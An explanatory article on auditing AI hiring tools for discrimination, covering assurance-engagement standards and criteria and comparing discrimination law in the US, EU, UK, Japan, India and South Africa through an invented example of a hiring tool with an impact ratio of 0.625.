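# Auditing AI for non-discrimination: differing definitions of fairness and the limits of assurance

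## What an auditor is asked to confirm, and what assurance means

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system for non-discrimination examines whether the system disadvantages people because of traits such as sex or ethnic origin. Employers use AI systems to screen job applications, banks use them to assess borrowers, and public bodies use them to decide which benefit claims to check more closely. Customers, regulators and the people affected want evidence that the systems do this lawfully, and the organisations that build or run them ask auditors to provide it.

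People in this field use the word "audit" loosely. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practitioners who had audited hiring software under New York City's law, notes that the word is applied to journalists' experiments on systems they have no access to, reviews by a company's own staff, and examinations by independent outsiders with full access. Accountants use a stricter term, *assurance engagement*, for work in which an independent practitioner gathers evidence and reports whether a subject meets stated criteria, so that others can rely on the conclusion. The international rules for such work, outside the audit of financial accounts, are in International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised) (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide. The rules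 can be applied to almost any subject, from sustainability reports to compliance with a law, and accounting bodies now propose using them for AI.

### The client's request

In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* (November 2025), Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, describes a typical client as a large company that runs résumés through software and wants to be sure that the software does not systematically favour or disfavour protected groups. The accounting firm PwC sells a service that includes an independent view of the fairness of a client's AI systems. Deloitte and EY have been preparing AI assurance services too, according to City AM's *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools to tap in on client concerns*, which cites the Financial Times.

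Take an invented case. A provider, meaning an organisation that develops or supplies an AI system, sells a hiring tool in several countries. The employers who buy it are deployers, the organisations that use the system. The tool's record looks like this:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| B | 400 | 100 | 25% |

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. For group B, this is 25 ÷ 40, or 0.625. If the tool had selected applicants from group B at group A's rate, it would have selected 160 of them instead of 100.

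The provider now asks an auditor to confirm that the tool does not discriminate. The figures alone cannot show whether it does. Group B's applicants may have had fewer of the qualifications the jobs require, or the tool may mark applicants down for something irrelevant that is more common in that group. The tool operates under several countries' laws, but the provider has not specified which law to apply, which traits to consider, which statistic should decide the question, or which software version and months of use the confirmation should cover. Read literally, the request is for a guarantee that no applicant anywhere has suffered discrimination of any kind.

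*AI assessments*, a 2025 policy paper from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, warns that broad terms such as "fairness" are ambiguous unless defined further, and that vague criteria can make it hard to provide any assurance. Seamans asks, "What's the definition against which we're testing things?"

### The parts of an assurance engagement

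Under the IAASB's rules, an assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the provider, answers for whatever is being examined. The practitioner is the auditor. The intended users are those the auditor expects to use the report, here employers deciding whether to buy the tool, and perhaps regulators and job applicants. The auditor may be hired by any of several parties, including a legislature or the users themselves. In the example, the provider hires the auditor, so the party whose tool is being examined also negotiates the terms.

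The IAASB separates the *underlying subject matter*, which is the thing being measured, from the *subject matter information*, which is the result of measuring it against the criteria. How the tool treats applicants is the underlying subject matter, and the provider's statement "group B's impact ratio was 0.625" is subject matter information. In an *attestation engagement*, someone other than the auditor does the measuring, and the auditor concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement. A provider that had calculated its 0.625 correctly could therefore obtain a clean conclusion on that statement, even if the number is troubling. In a *direct engagement*, the auditor does the measuring. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* adapts both types to AI. It argues that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping, but that checking the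 client's own tests is more efficient when the client has an internal audit team.

Criteria are the benchmarks the auditor uses to judge the subject. Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and the IAASB expects it to be persuasive more often than conclusive. The auditor ends the engagement with a written conclusion.

Work that lacks some of these parts may still be useful, but it is not assurance. A consultant who helps the provider improve its tool gives advice. An accountant who recalculates the impact ratio at the provider's request and reports the number without drawing a conclusion performs what the profession calls agreed-upon procedures. Outsiders can easily miss the difference because sellers use the labels loosely. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that "assurance" is in many cases a regulated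 term, and that her company writes "evaluation report" to avoid misusing it.

### What makes criteria suitable

Before accepting an engagement, the auditor must establish that the criteria are suitable. The IAASB lists five qualities of suitable criteria, and the right-hand column below applies each to the hiring tool.

| Quality | What it requires | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The resulting information helps the intended users decide | An employer learns little from an average over everything the provider sells |
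| Completeness | The information omits nothing that could reasonably affect users' decisions | A test by sex alone leaves out ethnic origin |
| Reliability | Different auditors in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results | "Selected" needs one meaning, such as an invitation to interview |
| Neutrality | The information is free from bias | The provider may not pick the one statistic that flatters its tool |
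| Understandability | The intended users can understand the information | A personnel manager can tell what a ratio of 0.625 means |

"The tool does not discriminate" is not a reliable criterion, because two competent auditors could interpret it differently, test different things and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The IAASB rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria. An auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable must raise this with the client, and if the client cannot fix them, the auditor "shall not accept" the work as an assurance engagement. The only exception is work the law requires the auditor to do, and even then the report may not claim to follow the international standard.

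An auditor who refuses an engagement may still give assurance on one aspect of the subject if suitable criteria exist for that aspect, but may need to make clear that the report leaves out the rest. For example, the provider could ask for a conclusion only on group B's impact ratio in one country during one year. Under the IAASB's guidance, the auditor considers whether the chosen part meets the users' needs and whether the client is leaving out more significant parts with worse results. A provider whose tool shows good results by sex but poor results by ethnic origin, for instance, has a reason to request an audit by sex alone.

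Much then depends on who writes the criteria. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, or if a recognised body of experts has issued them after a transparent process and they meet the users' needs for information. It also allows criteria written for a single engagement, provided they do not produce a report that misleads its users, and considers it desirable for the users or the client to acknowledge that these criteria suit the users' purposes. AI audits currently tend to use criteria of this second kind. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* summarises a 2025 report in which the American and Canadian accountancy institutes name the lack of suitable criteria, including for fairness, as one of the more prominent obstacles. Their workaround is to have the audited party, or the party that hires the auditor, select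 the criteria. Supkis Cheek calls the resulting discussion "scope negotiation".

The choice of criterion can decide the outcome. The IAASB's example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases, with different results for the same customers. The hiring tool, with an impact ratio of 0.625, fails if the criterion is a ratio of at least 0.8, the threshold in a well-known American rule of thumb. If the criterion is instead that the software receives no information about an applicant's group, the same tool, with the same 100 successes among 400 applicants, may well pass.

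### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion on whether the subject meets the criteria. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement.

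Suppose the auditor is examining the provider's statement that the ratio is 0.625. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would study the internal controls over the figures, checking for example how each employer's decisions reach the provider's records and whether staff apply the controls in practice. The auditor would also look for unusual changes in monthly totals and might retrace a sample of the 1,400 applications. For limited assurance, the auditor might ask staff how they compile the figures and look for unusual changes in quarterly totals. If something looked wrong, the auditor would have to investigate until the doubt was resolved.

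The IAASB does not express limited or reasonable assurance as a percentage. Limited assurance can range from a level that raises users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to one just below reasonable assurance. Because this range is so wide, the report must summarise the work done. The more serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be for users, the more assurance they need for it to be meaningful, which is an argument for reasonable assurance where people's jobs are at stake. An auditor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason.

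Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because auditors test samples, controls can fail, and much of the evidence requires judgment. An auditor therefore could not guarantee that a tool is free of discrimination, even if everyone agreed on what discrimination meant. Limited assurance, the lower level, does not help with a vague request either. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, because changing the amount of testing does not correct the criteria.

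### Where financial auditors get their criteria

Investors want to know whether a company is sound, which is also a vague question. A financial auditor gives an opinion on a narrower one, whether the company has prepared its accounts in line with a published set of accounting rules. ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, uses International Financial Reporting Standards as the example. Neither the company nor its auditor writes these rules for a particular audit, and investors can compare companies that follow them.

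The law is the natural place to look for an equivalent for discrimination. Most discrimination law forbids discrimination based on certain traits, such as sex or ethnic origin, which are called *protected characteristics*. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as a hiring tool would if it took points off an application because it came from a woman. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, a tool that favours applicants with no employment gaps applies the same rule to everyone, but it disadvantages women wherever they are more likely than men to have stopped work to raise children. The employer then needs a good enough reason for the rule. In American law, the rough equivalents of direct and indirect discrimination are *disparate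 treatment* and *disparate impact*.

A ratio like group B's 0.625 can prompt an inquiry into indirect discrimination, but it cannot settle one, because whether the employer has sufficient justification depends on the job and on the alternatives. The ratio is even less useful for detecting direct discrimination. A tool could mark down applicants for belonging to group B, offset the penalty elsewhere in its scoring, and still produce equal selection rates.

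ICAEW offers a test for whether an auditor can use a statute alone as the criterion. The auditor considers whether two materially different presentations of the same subject could both count as "properly prepared" under the law. If they could, the law is probably too vague to use alone, and management has to write down how it has applied the law and why, so that the auditor can use both together. A bare ban on indirect discrimination would probably fail this test. One provider might compare groups' selection rates among all applicants, while another compares them only among applicants who meet the job's minimum requirements. Both could say in good faith that they were showing whether the tool disadvantages a group, but their ratios might differ widely. Some laws are more specific, and countries disagree about which traits to protect and what counts as justification, so whether the statute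 is enough depends on where the employer uses the tool.

Technical standards are another possible yardstick. ACCA and EY suggest that an auditor could use ISAE 3000 to judge a company's management of AI against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. That would be a genuine assurance engagement with a published yardstick. But it would cover how the company organises its work, and a well-organised company can still sell a tool with an impact ratio of 0.625. ICAEW also cautions that ISO/IEC 27001, a comparable standard for information security, is not suitable until someone turns it into specific objectives for the company concerned. The same caution probably applies to ISO/IEC 42001.

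### The Tokyo study group and the expectation gap

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* is an early and unusually frank account of the problem. The University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives published it in October 2023 to report the findings of its AI Audit Study Group, which had met about once a month since June 2022 and interviewed outside experts. The group included staff of Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, Deloitte's Japanese firm, so some members knew the work from the auditor's side.

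The group listed fairness among the things an AI audit might have to prove, but described it as difficult to define precisely and to verify. At the time there were no agreed standard criteria or procedures for AI audits, so auditors had to design their own and judge the results themselves. The group used the example of a service that makes hiring decisions from application papers and recorded interviews. It noted that employers had always had wide discretion over whom they hired, and that no uniform standard of fair recruitment existed even for human recruiters, so an auditor of hiring software has no existing standard to apply.

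Accuracy is not a substitute for fairness either. The group observed that a model may be good at picking out strong employees and still make discriminatory judgments. An employer can also check only part of a model's accuracy, because it sees how the people it hired perform but never finds out how the people it turned away would have done. In the invented example, even if every selected applicant got a job, nobody could check how the other 900 of the 1,400 applicants would have performed, including 300 from group B.

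The group's main warning followed from this and concerned what accountants call the *expectation gap*, the difference between what the public thinks an audit confirms and what it does confirm. The public might expect an auditor to verify a claim such as "this AI completely eliminates the biases everyone believes are present". In practice, the group wrote, the auditor can confirm that the system's performance indicators fall within thresholds set beforehand, and that it "conforms to the fairness criteria defined by the auditor and management". Sometimes the auditor cannot confirm even that, and can vouch only for the provider's internal controls.

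The IAASB's rules, which predate the market for AI audits, support much the same description of assurance. Under them, an assurance conclusion always concerns a subject measured against criteria and is never absolute. This support matters because the group's own description may be self-interested. Accounting firms gain from describing their product modestly, since they may have to pay when a report turns out to be wrong, and the group did suggest that AI auditors might need liability exemptions or insurance.

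The group's formula is weak because it lets the auditor and management define the fairness criteria between them, leaving out the employers who buy the tool and the applicants it sorts. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users selected the criteria or helped to select them, and its guidance tells the auditor to consider who chose the criteria and how much room for bias there is in applying them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* goes further and calls for criteria that are standardised and public. Public criteria would let outsiders see what an auditor had tested, but would not by themselves give outsiders a say in the choice.

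The gap remained two years later, when ACCA and EY urged policymakers to address what people expect of AI assessments and to explain the limits of those assessments. Such a gap can arise without dishonesty. Suppose the provider and its auditor agree on the criterion that the hiring tool receives no information about an applicant's group. The tool meets this criterion, and the auditor reports exactly that. An employer then writes "independently audited for fairness" on its careers page. An applicant from group B who reads this has no reason to suspect that the tool selects people from group A at 1.6 times the rate for group B.

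## Establishing what counts as discrimination in each country

Whether a rejected applicant from group B has a legal complaint depends on where she applied and what distinguishes group B from group A. A British tribunal would probably require the employer to justify the tool's impact ratio of 0.625. In Japan, that ratio alone would rarely matter. In South Africa, the outcome would depend largely on which of the two groups apartheid had excluded.

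### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal statutes cover age and disability. The Supreme Court read disparate impact into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to success in the job, and both disproportionately kept out Black workers. The Court held that a lack of discriminatory intent did not excuse the company.

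Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A claim that reaches trial now has three steps, which even a government opinion hostile to the doctrine, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out in the usual way:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer then has to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
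3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The ratio of 0.625 supports only the first step of group B's case, and may not be enough even for that. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that compared a salmon cannery's mostly non-white cannery workers with its mostly white staff in other jobs, because the comparison did not show that any specific hiring practice had caused the difference. Group B's applicants can point to a specific practice, the tool, but the employer might reply that many of the 1,400 applicants lacked a licence the job requires and should be left out of the comparison.

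An employer cannot defend a screening test with unequal pass rates by pointing to its final hires. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a state agency's written test at about 68% of the white rate, but the agency then promoted enough of those who passed that Black candidates did better overall. The US Supreme Court held that the candidates eliminated by the test could still sue. An auditor who examines only the end of a hiring process can therefore miss a legal problem at the screening stage, where employers tend to use AI.

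The best-known threshold in the field, the *four-fifths rule*, comes from agency guidelines rather than the statute. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate. A panel advising California's fair employment agency had settled on the same figure in 1972. To satisfy the rule, the tool would have had to select at least 32% of group B, or 128 people instead of 100.

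The Guidelines let the agencies find adverse impact in a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, and disregard a larger one if it is based on small numbers of people. Courts never had to follow the four-fifths rule, and a plurality of the Supreme Court observed in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) that they had used it only as a rule of thumb. Judges often look instead at whether chance could explain the gap. An employer can lose a case with a ratio above 0.8, or win with a lower one by showing that its practice is job-related.

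Title VII mainly covers employers, employment agencies and unions, but software providers may also face claims under it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that an applicant could pursue disparate impact claims against a provider of screening software on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent.

### What *Ricci v. DeStefano* prevents an employer from doing

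Suppose the provider wants to raise the ratio of 0.625. The simplest method would be to add points to every application from group B, or to give that group a lower pass mark. American law forbids this if the groups differ by race or sex, because the 1991 Act bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

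*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer may do even when it leaves individual scores unchanged. New Haven, Connecticut, had held promotion exams for firefighters. Among candidates for lieutenant, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of about 0.54, which is worse than group B's. The city feared a disparate impact suit and discarded the results. Firefighters who had done well, all white except one who was Hispanic, sued and won. The Court held that an employer may take such race-based action only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large statistical gap is not enough. The employer also needs evidence that the test was not job-related, or that the employer had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative.

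The majority allowed an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. On that reasoning, a provider could drop a feature that predicts nothing about job performance and lowers group B's scores, and release the new version for future applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, takes a stricter view. Under its 2026 opinion, even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if the purpose was to alter the racial balance. Much ordinary work on reducing bias in AI would be legally risky under that view, because its purpose is to change the groups' results.

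### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which rejected the disparate impact theory of discrimination, arguing that it creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory. The Office of Legal Counsel supplied the constitutional argument against it on 9 June 2026, at the EEOC's request.

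The Office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so an employer who faces liability for unequal results has a reason to hire by race until the results look equal. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and in the Office's view the government may not escape that ban by pressing private employers to discriminate instead. The Office proposes to save the statute from being struck down by treating disparate impact as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination.

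That reading changes all three steps of a case. At the first, claimants must strictly prove that the practice itself caused the gap. At the second, aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be job-related, and only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" can create liability. At the third, claimants must produce an alternative that works as well and costs no more. The Office also criticizes the burden of the Uniform Guidelines, which list 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the kind of validation study (a study of whether a selection method measures what the job needs).

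Former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that since 1964 Title VII has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive. They object that the Office relies on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and cites no evidence that the doctrine makes employers decide by race. They also warn that the opinion would let employers use AI tools without checking them against the requirements of the job. Burrows's *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) adds that AI screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

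*Ricci* shows that the pressure the Office describes can be real, since New Haven threw out its exam for that reason. But one case does not show how common such behaviour is, and the Court dealt with it without abandoning disparate impact. The former officials have the better argument on the statute's wording. Congress required the employer to demonstrate job-relatedness, and in 1991 it reversed the part of *Wards Cove* that had eased that burden. A presumption in the employer's favour is hard to reconcile with that text. Both sides have a stake, since the former officials are defending the policy they enforced and the Office was carrying out an executive order.

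The difference could decide group B's case. On the traditional reading, the employer needs evidence that the tool's scores relate to job performance. On the Office's reading, group B loses if there is any plausible connection, and a résumé screener that looks at experience and qualifications would usually have one. A system that ranks people by patterns nobody can interpret would be a harder case, because the employer might be unable to identify the connection.

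The opinion has not changed the statute. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. Private applicants can still sue under Title VII, and the opinion expressly does not address disparate impact claims about age.

Federal agencies are dropping the Guidelines one by one. In July 2026 OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its hiring regulations but kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis. The Labor Department rescinded its rules for federal contractors, effective 26 October, and HR Daily Advisor reports that this also rescinded the department's version of the Guidelines. The EEOC projected a final rule rescinding its own version in November 2026, effective in January 2027, according to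 the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In June, however, the government extended its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements to June 2029, although the EEOC has proposed ending those too, as DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, notes.

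Employers also lose what the National Law Review article describes as a safe harbour, since courts recognised a defence for employers that had validated their tests by the Guidelines' methods. Auditors lose a convenient source of criteria. Once the issuing agencies have withdrawn the four-fifths threshold, an auditor can still use 0.8, but has to explain why, because they can no longer comfortably presume that it is suitable on the grounds that it is official.

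### State rules that survive the federal change

Several states have moved the other way. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act so that, from 1 January 2026, an employer violates civil rights law by using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring or promotion. The amendment also forbids using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups and requires employers to tell people that they are using AI.

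California's rules on automated decision systems took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing law on adverse impact to hiring software and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They also allow courts to consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well it did so and how it responded to the results. An audit can therefore become evidence, and an employer that ignored a bad result could be worse off than if it had not commissioned the audit. New Jersey adopted rules in December 2025 that spell out disparate impact under its Law Against Discrimination and expressly extend it to automated tools.

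Colorado passed the most ambitious of these laws in 2024. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on both developers and deployers to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended disparate impact. In 2025, amid pressure for a rewrite, the legislature postponed the start date from February 2026 to the end of June 2026. An executive order in December 2025 then singled out the Colorado law for criticism and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An auditor who cites Colorado law has to check which text was in force when the audited decisions were made, rather than rely on the 2024 version.

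New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio. A provider selling across the United States faces one federal statute, which the federal government reads narrowly, and states that apply their own tests. The National Law Review article advises employers that operate in several states to treat the strictest jurisdiction's rules as the practical minimum.

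### Particular disadvantage in the European Union and the United Kingdom

EU directives forbid discrimination at work on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010, which originally implemented those directives in Great Britain, lists nine characteristics, adding gender reassignment and marriage, among others. In both systems, a neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a group at a *particular disadvantage* without objective justification, regardless of intent.

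Neither EU nor British law has a threshold like the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999) the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule under which employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The court doubted that this gap was large enough on its face, but said a smaller gap could suffice if it persisted over a long period. When the case returned to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, a majority found that the gap had persisted and that the rule disadvantaged women. The government still won because it had justified the rule.

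The claimant does not have to explain why the disadvantage arises. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test before they could be promoted. Ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test disadvantaged the group and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves, but not what in the test caused it. The ruling is important for AI because the reason for a model's pattern of scores may be just as obscure. On the figures, a claimant from group B would probably succeed at this stage if the groups differ by ethnic origin and the comparison is with people in the same position.

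The EU court reached a related result in the *Danfoss* case (1989). A Danish company paid salary supplements that nobody outside management could understand, and women earned 6.85% less than men on average. The court held that where a pay system is wholly opaque and women earn less on average over a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. By analogy, a court may hold it against an employer that it cannot explain its hiring tool.

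Courts can also find discrimination without statistics. The directives cover a practice that *would* put a group at a disadvantage, so a court may reason from how the rule works. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found, without needing selection rates, that the delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated indirectly through a system that ranked riders by reliability. The system lowered the ranking of riders who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time, whatever the reason, and so penalised those who had joined a strike. An auditor who calculates ratios but never examines the rules behind the scores could miss such a case.

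The EU court set out the test for justification in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a department store that excluded part-time staff from its pension scheme. The employer's measure must serve a real business need and be both appropriate and necessary for meeting it. Courts call this test *proportionality*. For the hiring tool, finding capable staff is plainly a legitimate aim, but the employer would also have to show that the tool identifies them and that no reasonable method would do so with less harm to group B. In EU law, saving money cannot by itself justify the disadvantage, whereas the Office of Legal Counsel argues that American courts should reject an alternative that costs the employer more.

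*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) states that a court may find a system discriminatory even if it looks fair on a given metric, and may accept a disadvantage that looks bad on the metric if the employer justifies it. The metrics remain useful for spotting risk. The project, which brought together computer scientists, lawyers and staff of the Spanish job platform InfoJobs, also found that industry users want recommended thresholds for triggering alerts in a monitoring system. Companies can set their own thresholds, but discrimination law does not provide them. The EU's AI Act adds duties to look for bias in hiring systems, but it does not provide a numerical test for discrimination either.

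Adjusting the tool in favour of group B is also difficult here. Adding points for ethnic origin would be direct discrimination against group A, which an employer generally cannot justify as proportionate. EU law allows *positive action*, meaning measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. The court developed the limits on such measures in cases about women. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in posts where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because the employer still had to consider whether reasons specific to an individual man favoured him.

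The Equality Act likewise lets an employer prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group in recruitment only if that candidate is as qualified as the other, and forbids a general policy of preferring the group. Cheshire Police treated 127 candidates who had passed an interview as equally qualified, then used protected characteristics to choose among them. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against a white heterosexual man, because the candidates were not in fact equally qualified. A hiring tool could repeat this mistake automatically by grouping scores into wide bands and picking from each band by ethnic origin.

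### Employer discretion in Japan

Japanese law gives employers wide freedom to choose whom they hire. In the *Mitsubishi Plastics* case (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company could in principle refuse to hire someone because of his beliefs, unless a statute specifically restricted its freedom to do so. The statutory ban on discrimination by nationality, creed or social status covers working conditions after hiring. Separate laws now restrict discrimination in recruitment by sex, age and disability, but no general statute forbids private employers to discriminate by ethnic origin when they hire. This is the background to the Tokyo study group's observation that there was no uniform standard of fair recruitment even for human recruiters.

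The Equal Employment Opportunity Act's provision on indirect discrimination covers only sex, and only three practices listed by the labour ministry: requiring a certain height, weight or physical strength in recruitment; requiring people to accept transfers that involve moving house; and requiring past transfers for promotion. An employer can defend a listed practice by showing a legitimate reason, such as the nature of the duties. If groups A and B are men and women and the ratio of 0.625 arises from the tool's scoring of career gaps, the provision does not apply, because that scoring is not a listed practice. It also does not apply if the groups are ethnic groups.

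Courts may also find indirect discrimination in practices that are not on the ministry's list. In May 2024 the Tokyo District Court ordered AGC Green Tech to compensate a woman because its housing benefit went in practice almost entirely to men. The benefit was not on the list, but the court treated it as indirect discrimination contrary to the purpose of the Act. The case concerned benefits for existing staff, and it is uncertain whether courts will extend its reasoning to hiring, where they have given employers the most freedom.

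Under the ministry's guidelines, Japanese employers may favour women in job categories where women make up less than 40% of the workforce, if the aim is to reduce the imbalance. An adjustment that would break American law could therefore be lawful in Japan, even though the gap that prompted it might have been lawful there too.

### Redress for past exclusion in India and South Africa

India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate on grounds that include religion, race, caste and sex, and abolishes the practice of treating some castes as "untouchable". It also permits *reservation*, which sets aside public jobs for groups that the caste system or poverty has held back. When the central government recruits directly by open competition across the country, it reserves 15% of posts for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes, 27% for Other Backward Classes and 10% for poorer people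 outside those groups. In *State of Kerala v. N. M. Thomas* (1976), several Supreme Court judges reasoned that such preferences are a way of achieving equality and not an exception to it. The Court has also set limits on reservation, including the general ceiling of 50% for backward classes that it set in *Indra Sawhney* (1992).

Public recruiters in India accordingly publish separate pass marks for different categories of applicant. A tool built for them would have to use each applicant's category to choose the pass mark, which the American Act of 1991 prohibits for race. Reservation does not generally apply to private employers, and India has no comprehensive statute against discrimination in private hiring, although individual laws deal with sex, disability and untouchability.

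Indian courts can also treat unintended disadvantage as discrimination. In *Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), the Supreme Court found that the army's criteria for giving women officers permanent commissions indirectly discriminated against them. The army had judged older women by medical standards that men had met much earlier in their careers, and had relied on appraisals written when women had no prospect of a permanent post. The case involved a public employer and leaves open how far private companies must follow the same principle.

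South Africa goes further in private employment. Its Employment Equity Act of 1998 forbids *unfair* discrimination, direct or indirect, on a long list of grounds that includes race, language and HIV status, and on any other arbitrary ground. When a claimant alleges discrimination on a listed ground, the employer must prove that it did not happen or that it was rational and fair, or otherwise justifiable. The Act also bans psychological tests "and other similar assessments" unless they are scientifically valid and reliable, can be applied fairly to everyone and are not biased against any group. An AI system that infers personality from a video interview would very probably have to meet those conditions, but the argument for applying them to a résumé screener is weaker.

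Because the Act prohibits only "unfair" discrimination, it allows affirmative action. Employers with 50 or more staff must take measures to bring Black people, women and people with disabilities into their workforce, and since 2025 the government has set numerical targets for each sector. The Act permits preferential treatment and numerical goals but not quotas, and it does not require employers to bar anyone else's advancement absolutely. The Constitutional Court held in *Minister of Finance v Van Heerden* (2004) that such measures, if properly designed, are part of equality. In *Barnard* (2014) it upheld the police's decision not to promote a white woman who had scored highest in the interviews, because white women were already over-represented at that level.

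The legal significance of the ratio therefore depends on which group is which. If group A is white and group B is Black, the ratio of 0.625 is evidence of unfair discrimination and suggests that the employer may miss its targets. If group A is Black and group B is white, the same ratio might result from a lawful employment equity plan. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that Title VII gives members of majority and minority groups the same protection against direct discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that this must also hold for disparate impact.

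### Why a common definition would not settle the matter

| Legal system | Who is protected at work | Does unintended disadvantage count? | Is there a number? | What justifies a disadvantage | How far an employer may favour a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin; also age and disability | Yes, but federal agencies have stopped pursuing it | 0.8 as a rule of thumb, now on its way out | Job-relatedness and business necessity | Very little; no separate scores or cut-offs |
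| European Union | Sex, ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | None | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means | Tie-breaks, with attention to each individual |
| United Kingdom | Nine characteristics | Yes | None | Proportionate means to a legitimate aim | Tie-breaks between equally qualified people |
| Japan | Mainly sex, age and disability | For sex, in three listed practices and perhaps beyond | None for disadvantage | A legitimate reason, such as the duties | Women, where they hold under 40% of posts |
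| India | Caste, sex, religion and others against the state; patchy in private firms | Yes, against the state | Quotas for public posts | Needs of the job; case law is young | Reserved posts and separate pass marks in the public sector |
| South Africa | A long list, plus any arbitrary ground | Yes | Sector targets for larger employers | Fairness, or an inherent requirement of the job | Larger employers must take measures, short of quotas |

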